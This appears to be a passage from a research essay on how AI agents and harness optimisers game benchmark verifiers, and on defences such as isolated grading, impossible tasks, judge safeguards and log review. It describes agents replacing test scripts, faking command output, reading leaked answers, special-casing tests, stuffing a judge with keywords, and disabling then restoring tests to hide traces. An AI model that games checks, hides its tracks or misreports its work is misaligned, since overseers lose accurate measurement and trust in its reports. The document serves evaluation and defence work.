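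The repaired verifiers also accepted fewer honest attempts. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference, and the test rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

### Grading outside the agent's reach

The most successful published exploit on Terminal-Bench leaves a background program running that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with one that reports success. The exploit worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after. As with BenchJack's repairs, patches help little as long as the agent and the verifier share an environment.

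A verifier can grade the agent's work outside the container where the agent ran. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) stops that container at the end of the session, copies out the working folder, and runs hidden tests on the copy in a new container. Stopping the old container ends any background program, and copying only the working folder leaves behind a fake version of Python installed elsewhere. A file planted in the working folder would still be copied, so a designer should copy only the files that the task asks for and take everything else from a clean source.

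This works less well when the result of a task is the state of the machine. One task in the audit asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. An agent passed by replacing the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Another task asked for secure deletion, which means overwriting a file several times before removing it. Inside a container, the result looks the same as that of ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that no change to the verifier can fix that task.

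A clean environment also has to keep the answers away from the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that reviewed contracts on a machine where earlier runs had left files containing the expected answers. The agents read the answers from those files and scored 47 out of 47. In a clean environment without tools, the same set-up scored 32 out of 47, though losing the tools may explain part of the drop.

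Leaks can also distort comparisons between agents. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access. Removing the version history and restricting the internet cut the lead to 6.0 points, because the newer model's score fell while the older model's barely changed. A search that compares two harnesses in a leaky environment could similarly favour the one that looks up more answers.

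### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Impossible tasks can expose special cases in the agent's own code, which a clean container doesn't remove. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary coding tasks and makes their tests conflict with the written instructions. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent can read the tests, but it is prompted to follow the written instructions and report any conflict, so a pass shows that it broke its instructions.

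In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks built from SWE-bench by changing one value, but only 2.9% of those built from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a human gave it an honest alternative and cut its pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%. Later experiments have kept the option to stop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied 20,111 agents on problems from the same benchmark and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

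Newer models still cheat on such tasks, but at very different rates. On LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value, Ghosh found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. Every pass came from a special case in the solution. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the agent not to special-case tests cut Sonnet's passes on 60 of the tasks from 22 to 1, with no measurable loss on ordinary tasks. But a harness search can edit the prompt, and would tend to drop that sentence if cheating raised the score.

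A designer can check a winning harness by mixing a few impossible tasks into the final evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends this because of a mistake in one of its 47 contract cases, which expected the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. The agents with the perfect score had passed that case too, which revealed that they were copying the answers. Each set of cases now includes one like it, and any perfect score triggers an audit.

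One impossible task is enough to expose a trick that works everywhere, but detecting occasional cheating takes more. If an agent cheats on 43% of impossible tasks, as Sonnet 5.5 did, five tasks will reveal it about 94% of the time. If it cheats on 5.6%, as Opus 5.5 did, five tasks will reveal it only a quarter of the time, and a 90% chance requires about 40. Easy tasks are the best ones to make impossible, because the models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on impossible versions of easier tasks.

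The converted tasks need checking too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with a contradiction because the altered test files were broken; some did not compile. An agent can't pass a broken file with a special case, so including these tasks would make it look more honest than it is. The measured cheating rate also depends on what counts as cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) counts any edit to the test file as cheating, and restores the original tests before grading to detect special cases.

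### A language model as the judge

Some searches get their score from a language model judge instead of tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of changes to such a judge's instructions, each meant to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The judge rated the code in 54 folders from 1 to 5.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact agreement | Average error |
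|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The paper concludes that rewriting the rubric stopped helping, and that only constraining the form of the answer made a difference. The evidence is weak. Each folder is worth 1.9 points, so rounds 2 to 5 differ from round 1 by at most two folders, and round 6 gained five folders over round 5. Also, 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from a model that the researchers had tuned to match human ratings.

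A clearer warning comes from another judge, which graded explanations of contract violations. An optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords, and had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

The paper therefore proposes letting fixed checks overrule the judge. Simple programs first check each proposed change to an agent's prompt. They limit the number of edits and new examples, look for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is unchanged. If a change fails any of these checks, it is rejected and the judge cannot reverse the decision. The judge then reviews the remaining changes and can reject them too. Even if the judge approves a change, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change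 if the pass rate falls.

In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them, but they then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a judge's approval can't replace measuring the pass rate. The paper reports no comparison without the safeguards, so their overall benefit is unknown.

Fixed checks can also cause the error. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the program that read them filled in a 3 each time. Human ratings averaged close to 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the version without a rubric.

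Fixed rules also miss many cheats. In one of Ghosh's studies, they caught 27 of 55, while a judge model caught all 55. The rules looked for test values copied into the solution and missed special cases written another way, such as a branch for inputs that are all zeros. However, no optimiser had worked against that judge. It makes sense to reject a result if either the rules or the judge flags it.

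### Reading the code and the run records

A harness is a program that people can read. Lee and colleagues, who built Meta-Harness, argue that overfitting is therefore easier to see in a harness than in a model's weights, because hard-coded answers and brittle chains of conditions are visible in the code. They are right about crude cases. A reader can also delete a suspicious line and rerun the tests, which has no simple equivalent for trained weights.

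The argument is weaker for changes that look general. Suppose a harness includes a rule to flag any contract longer than a certain number of months. The rule is sound if the number comes from an official standard, but overfitted if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* points out that the two rules can be word-for-word identical, so the reader needs to know where the number came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check was similarly hard to spot because the edit looked like routine tidying.

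Finished code also doesn't show how the agent worked. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible test, ran the test file and then restored the test. This left no trace in the final files, but it did appear in the log of the agent's commands, which Ghosh keeps outside the container, where the agent can't change it.

Run records are hard to check because they are so long. One evaluation in Meta-Harness can generate 10 million tokens, very roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Human reviewers therefore have to sample. If a trick occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including it. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 15 hours, though a reviewer who skims may not recognise the trick.

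Language models can read every record, but how much they catch depends on the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, they detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One agent had to make database code use new setting names in place of outdated ones. It let the outdated names take priority to satisfy the altered test and described this as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation. A year later, Ghosh's judge caught every cheat, but it reviewed only short problems, so it is unclear how well current models review large ones.

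False alarms add to the human work. Ghosh's judge flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. At that rate, the search of 5,340 attempts in the earlier example would produce about 130 false alarms. A person could check those in 33 hours, compared with 1,335 hours for all the attempts.

Asking the agent for a final report also helps. When Ghosh requested one, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, whereas Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats without a request. These agents had not been through a search that rewarded passing, so an optimised agent may be less likely to disclose its cheats.

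### Checks kept out of the feedback

Any check that feeds into the score becomes part of the optimisation target. A search that penalises edits to the test files will favour harnesses that pass in some other way, and the keyword example shows that an optimiser can find a judge's weakness without any hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges this problem in its own design. Its optimiser gets three attempts to pass the judge and has access to the earlier objections, so a change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit the judge better. Optimising a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide its intentions.

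Designers can best answer this objection by keeping some checks out of the feedback, because the optimiser can't adapt to a result it never receives. They can reserve the impossible tasks, a separate set of hidden tests and the review of run records for the winning agent. They should still repair known faults in the verifier, because otherwise the search rewards anything that exploits them.

A reserved check becomes less useful if designers repeat the search until something passes. Suppose the check catches 80% of gamed winners and accepts all the others. If half of all searches end with a gamed winner, one in six of the accepted harnesses is gamed. If nine in ten do, almost two thirds of the accepted harnesses are gamed, even though the optimiser never received a result from the check. After a failure, designers should therefore find out how the harness passed the verifier and repair that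 fault before searching again. They also need some new reserved checks, because the repaired verifier now includes part of what the old ones revealed.
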